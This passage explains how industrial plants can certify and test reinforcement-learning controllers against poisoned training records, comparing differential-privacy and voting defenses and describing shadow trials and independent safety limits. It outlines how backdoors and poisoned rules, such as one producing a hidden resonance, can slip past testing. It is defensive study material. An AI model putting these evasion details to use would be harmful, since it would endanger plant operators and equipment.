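Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain certificates from differential privacy, a technique for keeping a trained model from revealing too much about any one record. The trainer adds random noise whenever the network's parameters change. Training then has many possible results, and a few false records can shift their probabilities only slightly. For any set of policies $S$, and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by at most $r$ changes,

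$$P(\text{policy from }D\text{ is in }S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{policy from }D'\text{ is in }S)+\delta$$

Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers when the guarantee is strong. More noise strengthens it, and allowing more changes weakens it. This leads directly to a floor on the average reward:

$$J_{\text{poisoned}}\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J_{\text{clean}}-b\,\delta)$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward, and possible totals range from zero to $b$. If the clean average is 100, $b=150$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the poisoned average can't fall below 60.6.

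The reward floor applies to both continuous actions, such as valve openings, and discrete ones, such as switching a pump on or off. A separate guarantee, that an individual decision won't change, covers only discrete actions. For either guarantee, the amount of false data can be measured in whole trajectories or single records. COPA handles only discrete actions, and its reward guarantee requires a plant without randomness. To compute that guarantee, COPA has to search every run that the false data could cause, which limited it to 400 steps of a Freeway game that normally lasts 2,000.

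The researchers compared the methods at noise levels that gave about the same reward on clean data. (They used different datasets from Wu and colleagues, so the rewards differ from those above.)

| Game | Method | Reward, ordinary training | Reward with the defense, clean data | Average number of false trajectories tolerated per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA, 50 policies | 20.1 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
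| Freeway | Differential privacy | 20.1 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 policies | 385.4 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 385.4 | 320.8 | 7.6 |

Both defenses reduced the reward by about 16 to 18%. Differential privacy tolerated nearly six times as many false trajectories on Freeway but only slightly more on Breakout. On a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the noise reduced the reward by 6% to 14%. With a different learning method and the most noise, however, the Breakout reward fell by 74%.

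The paper's headline comparison makes the difference look much larger than it is. It reports that differential privacy can guarantee at least half of the Freeway reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But the differential privacy method trained on only 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories. COPA's figure makes sense only for its own dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where 0.008% is about ten. The new method is still a clear improvement, but it tolerates about seven times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA, rather than 900 times as many.

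The reward floor is an average over random training runs, so a plant that trains and installs just one controller could get one that performs below the floor.

### What would a certificate cover in a plant?

Games come in separate rounds, but a plant runs continuously, so someone has to decide where each trajectory begins and ends. The data-center team's 20 months of records for one room would give about 600 trajectories if each day were treated as one. If someone falsified a reading from March 3 to March 10, eight trajectories would be false. COPA counts those as up to 16 changes, while the 35–15 vote can withstand only nine.

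If the same records are cut into weeks, they give about 87 trajectories. The falsification then touches two of them, which count as four changes, and the vote's certificate covers that many. But each of the 50 policies is then trained on less than two weeks of operation on average. Longer pieces let the certificate cover a longer falsification, but they make the policies weaker.

If the tampering never stops, dividing the records differently doesn't help, because every part contains false data. The offset at the Berkshire power plant would have affected every trajectory for more than two years. One wrong number in the script that rescales temperatures would also affect every trajectory. Certificates that hold only up to a set number of corrupted trajectories are useful against an intruder who plants or alters a few runs. To guard against a tampered sensor, a plant needs a second instrument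 or a mass or energy balance check.

Voting is also difficult to apply to valves. If engineers divide a valve's range into steps of 5%, policies that choose 40% and 45% split the vote even though their choices are close. The median of the 50 suggested openings would be a natural substitute. If nine policies are corrupted, the median still lies within the range of openings that the other 41 suggest, though that range may be wide.

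Start-ups are the worst case. If a plant has records of 20 start-ups and trains 50 policies, at least 30 policies will have been trained without one, and those 30 can outvote the rest. With five policies, each would be trained on four start-ups, and if all five agreed, planting two false start-ups or altering one real one would not change the result. Differential privacy is also limited by the small number of start-ups. To limit the influence of any one start-up, the trainer would probably have to add enough noise to hide most of what the controller could learn from the other 19.

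A certificate also guarantees only that the false records didn't change the controller's decision, so it can cover a bad decision that the controller learned from accurate records.

### Testing the finished controller

Engineers can also test the controller itself, using evidence that doesn't come from the suspect archive.

In the simplest test, engineers feed the controller states from protected records and compare its actions with what a competent operator did or would do. The controller in the earlier mirrored-tank example, trained on false records that reversed the valve's apparent effect, would fail on the first record because it would add water to a tank that was already too full.

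These tests can also expose a controller that makes the wrong move only occasionally, like the earlier one that opens the start-up valve to 80% one time in ten. There is a 59% chance that this error would not appear in five real start-ups. Engineers can give the controller the same stored state 100 times in a few seconds, which reduces the chance of missing the error to about 0.003%.

A backdoor like those in the *BAFFLE* experiments will pass the test unless its trigger appears in the protected data. The recorded states also resulted from an operator's actions, so the test can't show where the controller's own mistakes would lead. A simulator can show this if engineers build it from physical knowledge and protected data. They could then apply slow oscillations at many frequencies to look for a hidden resonance, which the design-time limits in *BADControl* try to prevent. The simulator will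 still miss any effects its builders left out.

Engineers can test the new controller under live conditions by running it beside the existing one. Both receive the same readings and calculate an action at every step, but only the existing controller moves the valves. The engineers record where the two disagree. This catches wrong units, reversed signs and many strange responses at no risk to the plant.

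A trial that only logs the new controller's proposals can easily miss instability or a resonance, because the existing controller keeps the plant steady. In the example tank, suppose the existing rule is $u=-0.4x$ and the poisoned one is $u=-1.85x$. When the level is 2 cm too high, the existing controller lowers it by 0.8 cm, while the poisoned one proposes lowering it by 3.7 cm. The log shows larger corrections, which may be what the owner wanted. If the poisoned rule controlled the plant, it would produce the hidden resonance described earlier. The resonance won't occur during the trial, but an engineer who knows the valve's true effect can calculate it from the logged proposals.

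The trial also covers only the plant conditions that occur during it. A year-long trial alongside the old controller might include only two start-ups and no serious upset. Handing over control in stages, as the data center's operator did with its cooling units, limits the damage from any problems the trial missed.

Independent safety limits can work even if nobody understands the controller. A separate device with its own sensor shuts the process down, or takes over, when a level, pressure or temperature goes too far. In the tank whose deviation grows by half at each step, a device with a 50 cm limit would act on the fourth step after a deviation of 10 cm. The limit should come from the equipment's design, because a limit taken from the historian could be false too. The device also needs its own hardware, because intruders have disabled shutdown logic inside plants' ordinary controllers.

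The limits do not detect harm that occurs within them. A controller that holds a tank 40 cm too low, like the one trained on the falsified level readings, would never reach a 50 cm limit. A controller could also waste energy, wear out a valve or make a slightly worse product without reaching a limit. Shutdowns are also costly, and an attacker who wants to stop production succeeds by causing one.
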